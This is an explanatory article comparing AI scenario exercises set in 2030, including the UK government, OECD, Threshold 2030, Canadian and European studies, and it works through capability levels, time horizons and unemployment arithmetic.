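# Scenario exercises on AI in 2030, from narrow task automation to general cognitive labour

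## What a scenario exercise is

A scenario exercise is a planning method in which a group writes several different descriptions of the future, then works out what each would mean for a decision it has to make now. Governments, armed forces and companies use the method when they cannot confidently extrapolate from the past. Since 2023, public bodies, research groups and conference organisers have run a series of these exercises on artificial intelligence (AI), most of them set in 2030. Most also start from an assumed capability level, meaning the set of tasks that the best AI systems can do at least as well as people. These levels range from narrow tasks that a person specifies and checks to general cognitive labour, which is all work that consists of thinking and communicating, including setting the goals.

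Scenario exercises are part of a wider field called strategic foresight, whose practitioners work with several plausible futures at once instead of choosing the most likely one. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) includes a survey answered by 167 of these practitioners.

### One question, four answers

A minister who asks what UK unemployment will be in 2030 could get a scenario, a forecast, a piece of worldbuilding or a role-play exercise in reply, and she would learn something different from each.

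A scenario is an internally consistent description of a possible future, not a prediction. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, contains five. In Slow Burn, AI displaces mainly junior staff who do routine work, and sometimes the only sign is that firms hire fewer people. In Open Frontier, technology, finance and professional-services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who generally find new jobs, often at much lower pay. In Augmented Growth, overall unemployment holds steady because most firms use AI to produce more rather than to make drastic staff cuts. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches "recession-era levels", and only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. Unemployment is higher still in Take-Off, even though the economy grows fast. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume equally capable AI systems,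 so their outcomes differ because of other assumptions, including how much firms let the systems do without a person's approval.

The office attached no probability to any of the five scenarios, and it wrote all of them as if the UK government did nothing new. A real chancellor facing recession-era unemployment would respond, so the scenarios cannot describe what will happen, even if AI develops exactly as assumed. The office left out new policies deliberately, so that officials can test how a proposed policy would fare in each scenario, which planners call a stress test.

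A forecast is a probability or an estimate for a stated outcome, which anyone can later score against what happened. A hypothetical forecaster might put a 15% chance on the UK unemployment rate exceeding 8% in the last quarter of 2030. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. This forecaster would score (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 if unemployment stayed at or below 8%, and (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 if it went above. One score is little evidence of skill, but the average over a few hundred questions separates good forecasters from bad ones.

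A forecast of unemployment has to be precise. "Recession-era levels" would be too vague, since UK unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis and at almost 12% in the 1980s. The forecaster also has to choose a measure. The official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so an accountant who loses her job to AI and retires early does not raise it.

Worldbuilding means working out in detail how people, firms and governments would live and act in an assumed future. A worldbuilder would take the high unemployment in Transformation Economy as a starting point. The Government Office for Science traced some of its consequences: income-tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises, and populist parties campaign against AI. A worldbuilder could add more detail by following a paralegal in Leeds in the month after her firm lets her go, asking who pays her rent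 and whether the next job she can get is in a care home.

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, works this way throughout. Its Plateau scenario follows an imaginary company, FrontierAI, that stakes its position on one enormous training run in early 2027. In one ending, the new system disappoints and AI shares collapse, but people later get cheap, useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable system some months later, and outsiders break through its safeguards. Nobody can score a story like this, so readers can only ask whether each step follows from the one before and whether the story raises a problem that a single number would have hidden.

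In a role-play exercise, participants take parts, such as the chancellor, the head of an AI company and a union leader, and make decisions in turns while a facilitator announces the consequences. Armies call the military version a war game. The unemployment figure results from a chain of moves in which the company offers ministers cheap AI staff for the tax office, the union threatens a strike, and the chancellor retreats and brings in a levy on automated work. Other players would have reached a different figure, so the exercise is nearly worthless as evidence on the unemployment rate. The players learn about their own behaviour under pressure, including which information they lacked.

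A scenario workshop doesn't have to involve role-play. In Ottawa in March 2025, about 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent a day on five scenarios for national security. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the method intentionally includes futures that may look unlikely or extreme, and they invite readers to ask, "What if they occurred?"

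Some events combine scenario exercises with forecasting. In *Conference Report*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025) describe Threshold 2030, a two-day meeting in Boston in October 2024 that brought together 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. In many of the sessions, the organisers asked attendees to set aside their own expectations about AI and write about life under each of three assumed capability levels. In separate sessions, attendees made forecasts based on their own beliefs. Reading a number from the writing sessions as a forecast would therefore misrepresent what the attendees expected.

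### Terms that recur

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as reconciling a month's bank statements. A job combines many tasks with responsibility for them, so counting the tasks that AI can do does not show how many jobs will disappear. In the Plateau scenario, accountants rely every day on AI agents (programs that can take actions on a computer as well as answer questions) to reconcile accounts, but they remain accountants. Even in Slow Burn, the mildest of the British scenarios, many office workers spend their day supervising several agents.

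Compute is the processing power that developers and users need to train and run AI systems. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how AI systems use it. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, a large set of numbers. Training uses compute to adjust those numbers step by step as the model processes data, and every later use of the finished model takes more compute.

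The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model stays under its developer's control, so the developer can set the price and cut off users.

The time horizon is a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may take much less time.

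### Military and corporate origins

The method took shape in American military planning after the Second World War. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mostly for the US Air Force, wrote out how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, because there had been no war between nuclear powers from which to calculate odds. The oil company Shell brought the method into business. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning team had Shell's managers think through a steep rise in the oil price before one came in 1973. Both organisations still produce scenarios, and people who write about AI still borrow from them. The Centre for Future Generations took from RAND's *Emerging Technology Beyond 2035* the practice of tying technical breakthroughs to particular military and geopolitical events, and from Shell's *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*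 attention to supply bottlenecks. The centre also acknowledges that there is still no standard framework for using foresight to govern technology, and that its own procedure may not suit other studies.

### Why 2030

Planners chose 2030 partly out of habit, because they were already familiar with the date when AI became urgent. In 2015 the United Nations set 2030 as the deadline for its Sustainable Development Goals. In *Doing Business in 2030*, Park (2018) wrote four scenarios for BSR, a network of companies concerned with sustainability.

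That urgency produced the first British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials and experts put together quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK held in November 2023. The year 2030 was then about seven years away, which left time for AI to change a great deal but was still within the range of a department's plans. When the office revised the set in 2026, it explained that it had chosen to focus on outcomes by 2030, such as which cognitive tasks people will still do better than AI, because new models appear so fast that a text about any one of them is soon out of date. A near date also makes it easier to defend projections from measurements, such as those of Hobbs and colleagues, who extended past trends in AI progress to 2030 to make their scenarios more concrete. The British revision does include a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario,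 with a warning that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over that span.

A scenario set in 2030 now describes a less distant future than it once did. For someone reading in late 2026, many public budgets and most mortgages already run to that year.

### The main exercises

Most of these exercises address governments. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is the exception, written for businesses with the help of corporate strategy chiefs. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, hosted Threshold 2030 with Metaculus, a forecasting website.

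| Exercise | Organiser | Date | Scenarios | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK set | Government Office for Science | Written 2023, published April 2025 | 5 | Written narratives, with expert consultation and a small public engagement |
| Threshold 2030 | Convergence Analysis and Metaculus; report by Cheng and colleagues | October 2024, report February 2025 | 3 | Two-day conference with worldbuilding, economic diagrams and forecasting |
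| Canadian national security exercise | Centre for International Governance Innovation and Privy Council Office; report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota | March 2025, report 2026 | 5 | One-day workshop with a background paper |
| European think-tank study | Centre for Future Generations | August 2024 to April 2025 | 5, each with two endings | Dated stories with imaginary companies |
| Jobs paper | World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 4 | Short narratives from two factors, AI progress and workforce skills |
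| OECD paper | OECD; written by Hobbs and colleagues | February 2026 | 4, plus eight variants | Working paper with ratings of AI abilities |
| Second UK set | Government Office for Science with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | June 2026 | 5 | Written narratives with scores on six factors |

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI* (2026). They are easy to confuse with the Ottawa workshop's scenarios, which are a separate set.

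None of the sets is a sample of likely futures, so four grim scenarios out of five do not mean an 80% chance of a grim future. The Government Office for Science left largely benign scenarios out of its first set because most of the experts it spoke to agreed that governments would have to step in to contain the risks and secure the benefits. The organisers in Ottawa chose their scenarios to highlight neglected security risks.

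### AI systems in 2026

The sets also use different baselines for present-day AI. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. By then AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On precisely specified tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders judged a leading system's work at least as good as a human worker's 47.6% of the time. People were still better at learning continuously and solving unfamiliar problems. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science described systems that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human help and surpass experts in some domains. It put their time horizon in software engineering at about 12 hours as of February, but cautioned that this does not imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. The office called progress uneven and reported that China had taken the lead in open-weight systems. The difference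 in baselines is clearest at the low end of the scales. In the OECD paper's lowest scenario, AI in 2030 stays roughly where it stood in late 2025, whereas the lowest capability score in the second UK set represents AI systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

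## Levels of AI capability

The main exercises have different starting points and define capability levels differently. Threshold 2030 defined levels by the kinds of work at which AI outperforms people. The Government Office for Science asked whether AI matches an average person or an expert. Hobbs and colleagues began with the speed of progress and worked out what it would produce by 2030. Applying a conclusion from one exercise to another therefore requires checking what "better than people" meant in each.

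### Threshold 2030: kinds of work

Cheng and colleagues describe three levels that the organisers set in October 2024. At the lowest level, AI systems in 2030 are stronger versions of 2024's large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text, with similar structural limitations. They mostly respond to directions from people and do not take the initiative. A lawyer could get a better summary of a contract than in 2024, but the system would compare the contract with last year's only if she asked.

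At the middle level, AI outperforms people on 95% of well-scoped tasks, which have a clear goal, known inputs and a result someone can check. For example, finding every clause in a contract that breaks a written company rule is well scoped, but advising a client whether to sign is not, because the answer depends on what she wants and how far she trusts the other side. AI at this level is no better than people at combining tasks, handling several responsibilities at once or communicating with colleagues, and it needs oversight.

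At the highest level, AI outperforms people at all cognitive labour and can act as a "drop-in" replacement in nearly all jobs. The step from the middle level to this one is much bigger than the step from 95% to 100%, because the 95% applies only to well-scoped tasks. Suppose that 40% of the work in an office is well scoped. AI at the middle level would outperform the staff at 38% of their work (0.95 × 0.40). To reach the highest level, it would also need to outperform them at the other 62%, nearly all of which lacks a clear goal or a checkable result.

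Current training methods give a technical reason to expect AI to handle well-scoped tasks first. Developers now train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with known answers and training rewards the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and coding, but almost none arise in a year of teaching a difficult class. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this training appear to generalise less well than those from the older method, in which models learn to predict the next word. If that remains true, AI could stay near Threshold's middle level for a long time.

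### The UK set: average people and experts

The Government Office for Science grouped its five scenarios into three trajectories, which score 1, 3 and 5 for capability on a five-point scale.

In the first trajectory, which covers Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Even so, the systems write nearly all code and complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. They match a competent assistant at well-scoped tasks. Skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation, setting goals and sensitive judgement calls. The systems do not reliably retain skills they pick up after release.

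At the second level, which covers the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. People set the general direction, and the systems carry out work that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The systems improve with experience, partly through regular automated retraining.

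In the third scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It learns continuously, rarely makes errors and can pursue a goal over any length of time. The office attributes the jump to AI systems that take over AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next.

None of these levels is labelled artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI at or above human level across most cognitive tasks. The office advises policymakers not to fixate on that threshold, because experts do not agree on a precise definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

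### The OECD paper: rates of progress

Hobbs and colleagues define four scenarios, in which AI progress after 2025 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft are the analogue for a stall, because they got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips are the analogue for continued progress, having doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing is the one for acceleration, since its cost fell at an accelerating rate after 2000.

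The paper scores each scenario on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, because a rate of progress does not show what a system can do. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed these nine scales, which the OECD published in a trial version in mid-2025. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means human-equivalent performance.

| Indicator | What it covers | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
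|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps, including about what might have happened | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Producing new and valuable work, and judging its merit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
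| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting complex scenes in varied conditions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in a natural environment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

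The 2030 scores are hypothetical, and their whole-number scale hides any gain smaller than one level. When progress slows, five of the nine scores stay where they were in late 2024, although the paper describes the systems as "markedly more capable" than those of 2025.

The four main scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Eight variants relax that assumption. In Forgetful AI, a variant of the third scenario, memory and learning stay at level 3 instead of rising to 4. Social interaction and problem solving each end up a level lower than in the main scenario, because a system that cannot remember a colleague or the history of a problem does worse at both. In Simple AI Agents, a variant of the first scenario, only metacognition improves, which is still enough for AI to carry out simple computer tasks for a user with acceptable reliability.

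### What "24 days" means

Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario a time horizon at a 50% success rate. For software engineering, they started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. (Elsewhere they give the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 217 minutes, which looks like a slip, since 137 minutes is 2 hours and 17 minutes.) In the first scenario, the horizon doubles once and then stops growing. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In the third, the doubling time stays at seven months, and in the fourth, each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before.

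For the third scenario, eight doublings take 56 months and give 137 × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes. The paper lists the result as 24 days, counting 24 hours per day. But the time horizon counts hours of skilled work, so the same task would take a person about 73 eight-hour days, or more than three months of full-time work.

| OECD scenario | Software horizon in 2030 | In eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|
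| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Half a day |
| Progress slows | 2 days | 6 |
| Progress continues | 24 days | About 73 |
| Progress accelerates | Over 1 month | More than 91 |

This makes the third scenario more ambitious than its description, in which AI performs professional tasks that would take a person "roughly a month". Most readers would interpret that as about 20 working days.

The fourth scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if the acceleration were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and by 2037 if there were none.

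Software is one of seven areas in the projections, and AI's starting level varied widely among them. AI could answer science questions that take a person 741 minutes, but in general computer use, such as clicking through programs to reach a goal, it could only do tasks that take a person 1.8 minutes. A single time horizon for AI as a whole would hide this gap of about 400 to 1. Doubling times also varied, from 2.5 months for the science questions to 20 months for driving.

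### How far the levels match

The UK trajectories correspond fairly well to the upper three OECD scenarios. AI handles work that takes a person days in the first UK trajectory and the OECD's slowing scenario, and about a month's work in the second trajectory and the continuing scenario. At the top of both scales, it can work towards goals over any period. The match is weaker evidence than if two separate groups had reached it, because Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the UK set.

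Threshold's middle level falls between the first two UK trajectories. Its AI outperforms people on 95% of well-scoped tasks, while AI in the first UK trajectory matches a competent assistant at them. But AI in the second UK trajectory can also deal with stakeholders by email and sustain working relationships, which people still do at Threshold's middle level.

The stalling scenario has no UK counterpart.

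### Which people?

When the Government Office for Science writes of "an average human", it could mean the average of the whole population or of the people who do a task for a living. Nearly all adults would fail to translate a Hungarian lease into English, so an AI system could match the population average at this task and still be useless to a landlord, who would compare it with a professional translator. The Office's other test for the same trajectory, automating most of what a remote worker does, suggests the second meaning, because employers hire remote workers for skills that most people lack. Only the second meaning supports conclusions about jobs.

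The tests behind claims of human-level AI have the same ambiguity. Hobbs and colleagues list the human baselines for several well-known ones. The baseline is the score of online crowd workers for a reading test, the score of AI researchers for a language test, and the 95th percentile of exam candidates for a set of school and university subjects. If a chart shows AI passing "human performance" on all three, the term refers to a different group for each test.

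Expert comparisons are also demanding because a system that equalled the relevant specialist in every field, from tax law to organic chemistry to Hungarian, would have a wider range than anyone alive. The third UK trajectory assumes systems that outperform those specialists. That leaves a wide gap between a score of 3 and a score of 5, and no UK scenario has a 4.

### From tasks to jobs

Suppose that every job consists of 20 tasks and that each task has a 5% chance of being out of AI's reach, independently of the others. AI could then do about 95% of all tasks, but it could do every task in only about 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). About 38% of jobs would contain exactly one task that AI could not do, and the remaining 26% would contain two or more.

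The independence assumption strongly affects this result. Tasks that AI cannot do probably cluster in certain jobs. A hostage negotiator, for example, has many more of them than a data-entry clerk. If they clustered completely, 5% of jobs would consist entirely of such tasks and the other 95% would have none. If every job instead had exactly one, AI could not do every task in any job. So if AI cannot do 5% of tasks, the share of jobs in which it can do every task could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

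A job isn't safe just because AI can't do one of its tasks. If AI takes over 19 of the 20 tasks that each of a firm's 20 accountants does, the firm could give all the remaining work to one accountant and dismiss the other 19. It could also keep all 20 and take on far more clients.

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time, if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 97.5% and its chance of finishing rises to about 60%. This is one reason the OECD has a separate indicator for metacognition. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems often go off course on longer tasks and are worse than people at noticing it.

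### Screens and the physical world

Threshold's highest level covers only cognitive labour, yet Threshold describes AI at that level as a replacement for people in nearly all jobs. That is plausible for jobs done entirely at a computer. But a plumber has to reach a pipe behind a boiler as well as work out where the leak is. An AI system that outperformed her at diagnosis would still need her, or a very capable robot, to do the physical work.

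In the scenario where progress accelerates, AI scores 5 on seven of the nine OECD indicators but only 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a variant in which AI scores 5 on all nine. They also include Digital-Only AI, a variant of the scenario where progress continues, in which language and problem solving reach 4 while both physical scores stay at 2. Progress in robotics is slow partly because good training data is scarce and robots that work in one setting often fail in a new one.

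The horizons for driving and software could diverge widely. The OECD projections start from 93 minutes of driving without human intervention. Even in the accelerating scenario, this figure reaches only one day in 2030, while the software horizon exceeds a month.

In the Government Office for Science's first trajectory, robots do precise, repetitive work in controlled places such as factories. In the second, they do some jobs around people but are not widespread outside industry. They handle complex tasks in many industries only in the third.

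### The levels against measurements from 2026

The Government Office for Science cites METR figures showing that the software horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the office also cites a seven-month doubling time from a longer series. Still, the recent pace was clearly faster than Hobbs and colleagues assumed for continued progress.

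In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a horizon, testers need plenty of tasks long enough to make the system fail. Without them, they cannot distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one.

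Even the minimum of 16 hours is four times the horizon in the stalling scenario and a third of the 48 hours that the slowing scenario gives for 2030. At the older seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 48 hours in about 11 months and reach the continuing scenario's 24 days in about three years, by spring 2029. On this measure, AI in 2026 was running ahead of the OECD's continuing scenario.

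However, the measure covers only software tasks, and a success rate of 50% is too low for most employers. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%, about a fifth as long. If the ratio were the same for a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50%, its horizon at 80% would be about three hours.

AI's ability to complete long software tasks cannot show which of the three UK trajectories the world is on, because AI outperforms experts at software engineering in all of them. Work that can't be checked automatically would provide better evidence. Researchers could test whether a system can run a project whose goals change halfway through, or whether it does a job better in its sixth month than in its first.

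### The lowest levels

AI has already passed Threshold's lowest level in one important respect. That level assumed systems that wait for direction and do not act independently, which no longer describes the agents of 2026. In 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign in which AI automated 80–90% of the work, a case the Government Office for Science cites.

A system that works out and takes most of the steps in a break-in is acting independently in the ordinary sense, even though a person chose the targets and gave the order. That person's role would matter if the level had only ruled out AI that sets its own goals. Some of the structural limitations did remain, including the inability to keep learning from experience after release. Threshold's lowest level is now best read as a description of a world with chatbots but no agents, which had disappeared well before 2030.

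Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons why AI might stay at its 2025 level until 2030. Larger models might bring smaller gains, investment might collapse, and reasoning skills learned from mathematics and code might not carry over to other tasks. Companies had also been increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold a year, and they could keep that up only until this training took most of their total training compute, perhaps in 2026.

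Hobbs and colleagues also set out the case against a plateau. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a complete halt would break a long pattern. Even if larger models brought disappointing returns, they would probably still improve somewhat. A simple extrapolation in *AI 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also suggests that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs.

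In the OECD's stalling scenario, AI progress stops soon after 2025. The UK Government Office for Science has no such scenario, since even its lowest capability score represents substantial gains. Much of the difference is in timing, because progress in both of the office's low-capability scenarios slows only after 2028. The office also expects companies to get more out of existing models by building them into better products, even if the models improve slowly.

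On software tasks, AI measured in 2026 performed above its 2025 level, which rules out a plateau at that level. A later plateau is still possible, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop. That would leave AI well above their stalling scenario but possibly below the lowest UK score. The UK set has no scenario in which AI stops improving this year, so an official who wants to test a plan against that case would have to write it herself.

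## Reasoning from an assumed capability level

An assumed capability level specifies what AI can do but not what happens to jobs, pay and prices. Threshold 2030 shows clearly how experts fill that gap, because its attendees both reasoned from assumed levels and forecast the 2030 economy from their own beliefs. When they assumed the highest level, they described unemployment as high as 40%, but in their own forecasts they expected global unemployment to rise by about two percentage points.

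### Two days in Boston

The conference was held on 30 and 31 October 2024 and funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The organisers wanted to find out how economists think about extremely rapid AI progress. They also hoped to find better measures of AI's economic effects and to bring economists together with AI policy specialists, as Cheng and colleagues explain. The 30 attendees came from AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, universities such as MIT and Stanford, and international bodies including the UN and the OECD.

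On the first day, attendees worked independently and wrote more than 100 pages on how the economy and society might look at each of the three levels. They also answered ten forecasting questions on the Metaculus website in their own time that day. On the second day, they split into five groups to draw diagrams of economic cause and effect, and debated whether workers' share of world income would rise or fall by 2030.

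Keeping attendees' own expectations out of the essays helped them focus on what they knew. Otherwise, an economist who thinks human-level AI is fifty years away might spend her hour explaining why the highest level won't arrive, instead of writing about labour markets. The drawback is that readers can't tell from her essay how likely she thought that level was. She may have written three pages on mass unemployment while privately giving the level a one in a hundred chance of being reached.

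### From modest unemployment to 40%

At the lowest level, where AI systems are improved versions of those from 2024, attendees described modest unemployment, lower pay in the creative industries and only slight wage changes elsewhere. At the highest level, where AI outperforms people at all cognitive labour, they described people losing nearly all cognitive work to AI, unemployment of up to 40% and governments introducing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The summary by Cheng and colleagues contains no unemployment figure for the middle level.

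Across all the essays, attendees expected transport and technology-heavy fields to automate quickly, while skilled manual workers and people in prestigious posts would more often get help from AI than lose their jobs to it. They generally expected owners of capital to take a growing share of income, although some highly skilled and service workers might earn more. Prices would fall soonest for digital and knowledge-based services, but this would not always bring more business, because demand for some services, such as drawing up wills, barely responds to price.

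The 40% figure in the conference summary may cover only white-collar jobs. The newsletter essay *Threshold 2030*, by a teacher of AI and behavioural economics, quotes an attendee who thought the world could see "40% unemployment in white-collar jobs" by 2030, and the summary's figure may come from this remark. At that rate, if 5% of other workers were unemployed, overall unemployment would be 22.5% in a rich country where half the labour force does white-collar work, and 12% in a country where a fifth does.

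Either way, the figure is at the far end of a range, and the attendees did not agree on it. The same essay quotes another attendee, who expected the average person in a major city to live at subsistence level "as if in a favela", relying on AI for access to basic services. Such answers are useful for learning what an expert thinks could go badly wrong, but not how many of the other 29 attendees agreed.

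### Diagrams of cause and effect

The second day's diagrams made the reasoning easier to inspect. The groups each chose an economic outcome and drew the factors they thought would drive it, starting from measurable quantities. One diagram linked the median length of a clinical trial in 2030, through rules on testing drugs with AI, to total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. A reader who doubts that faster trials would raise productivity much can point to the link she rejects, which is harder to do with an essay.

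| Outcome | Main factors in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | Workers' skills, the quality of AI systems, the growth of knowledge, competition, and how easily labour and capital move to new uses |
| Share of cognitive work that AI automates | Access to AI, regulation, implementation and cost |
| Income inequality | Workers' mobility and access to AI, returns to capital, and how easily AI substitutes for people |
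| GDP of developing countries | Supply of energy and raw materials for AI, productivity gains, and demand for exported services |
| Quality of life | Physical safety and physical, mental, economic and environmental health |

The group that studied automation identified four obstacles that limit how much of what AI can do firms will hand over to it: access, regulation, implementation and cost. As an illustration, if AI could do all cognitive work but each obstacle cut the remaining usable amount by 30%, firms would automate only about 24% of the work (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The practical obstacles the group listed include limited trust in AI systems and a lack of digital information about a job. Neither improves automatically when a developer releases a better model.

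Another group measured inequality with the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. If the richest 10% receive 36% of all income and the poorest 40% receive 12%, the ratio is 3. The group tested its reasoning on transport, considering self-driving cars, robot maintenance jobs and more concentrated ownership of ride-hailing fleets. Fares that once went to drivers would then go mostly to fleet owners.

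The group working on developing countries took India as its test case. It expected AI to reduce demand for the outsourced services India sells, a serious threat to the country's economy, but also saw an advantage in its large pool of technical talent.

The groups then assumed that AI had reached the highest level and predicted measurable quantities for 2030. These predictions were numerical, like the forecasts on the Metaculus website, but they depended on an assumption that the attendees may not have believed.

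### The attendees' own forecasts

On Metaculus, according to Cheng and colleagues, attendees expected 6% more physicians and 9% fewer programmers by 2030, a "moderate (2%) increase in global unemployment" and a stable labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). They also expected the world's median income to rise by $2.56 a day.

The 2% increase must mean percentage points. World unemployment was 4.89% in 2024, according to Macrotrends' *World Unemployment Rate (1991-2024)*, so a relative increase of 2% would have raised it only to 5.0%. The newsletter essay gives the attendees' median forecast as 6.39%, a rise of 1.5 points from 2024, which rounds to 2. The question on the website also asked for the rate itself. In a public version, Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), 24 forecasters arrived at 6.44%.

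The 9% for programmers, by contrast, is a relative change, because the question asked for their number in 2030 as a percentage of their number in 2024. The median on the public version, Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024), was 91%, but opinion varied widely. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to a figure below 74%, a 25% chance to one above 118%, and a 15% chance to one above 150%. "A slight decrease" is therefore a poor description of the forecast, because it leaves out the substantial chances of a large fall and a large rise.

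Cheng and colleagues call the attendees' forecasts relatively conservative and close to conventional estimates, but this is doubtful for unemployment. Macrotrends figures imply that the world rate was about 6.6% in 2020 and 6.1% in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, so attendees expected unemployment in 2030 to be roughly as bad as it was then. Unemployment has moved little in that direction so far. Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports that the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) expected the rate to stay around 4.9% in 2026.

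Attendees could also expect AI to replace many more people than it leaves unemployed. On Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems*, from a tournament labelled with the conference's name, the estimate for 2030 is 9.75%. If about a tenth of workers lost their jobs to AI and unemployment rose by 1.5 points, roughly five out of six of them would have to find other work or leave the labour force. This calculation is crude because the two numbers come from separate questions. Still, the unemployment rate is a weak measure of disruption, because someone who moves from a law office to a warehouse at half the pay doesn't add to it.

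### Conditional and unconditional claims

A conditional claim is about what would follow if an assumption held, so it can be right even if the assumption turns out to be false. For example, the ILO's *WESO September 2024 Update* (2024) warns that generative AI could push the labour share down further if past patterns persist and governments do not respond more strongly, but adds that this "is not a prediction about AI effects".

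"If AI outperforms people at all cognitive labour by 2030, unemployment will reach 40%" is another conditional claim. "Unemployment will be 6.39% in 2030" is unconditional. It has no "if", so it must account for every level that AI might reach. One person can consistently make both claims if she thinks AI is unlikely to reach the highest level.

A simple case shows how unlikely it would have to be. Suppose that unemployment rises by 0 points at the lowest level, 2 at the middle level and 35 at the highest, which would bring it to about 40%. The expected rise is the average of the three, weighted by the probability of each level:

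expected rise = (P(low) × 0) + (P(middle) × 2) + (P(high) × 35)

Suppose a forecaster expects a rise of 2 points and puts 40% on the middle level, which contributes 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points. The highest level has to contribute the other 1.2, so its probability is 1.2 ÷ 35, or about 3.4%. The lowest level gets the remaining 56.6%. With these probabilities, she can sincerely describe mass unemployment when assuming the highest level and still forecast a two-point rise overall.

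The probability she gives the middle level hardly matters. If she gave it 20%, the highest level would get 4.6%, and even if she gave it nothing, the highest level could not exceed 5.7%. The size of the assumed disaster matters much more. If 40% unemployment applied only to white-collar jobs, raising the overall rate by 7 points to about 12%, the highest level could get 17%.

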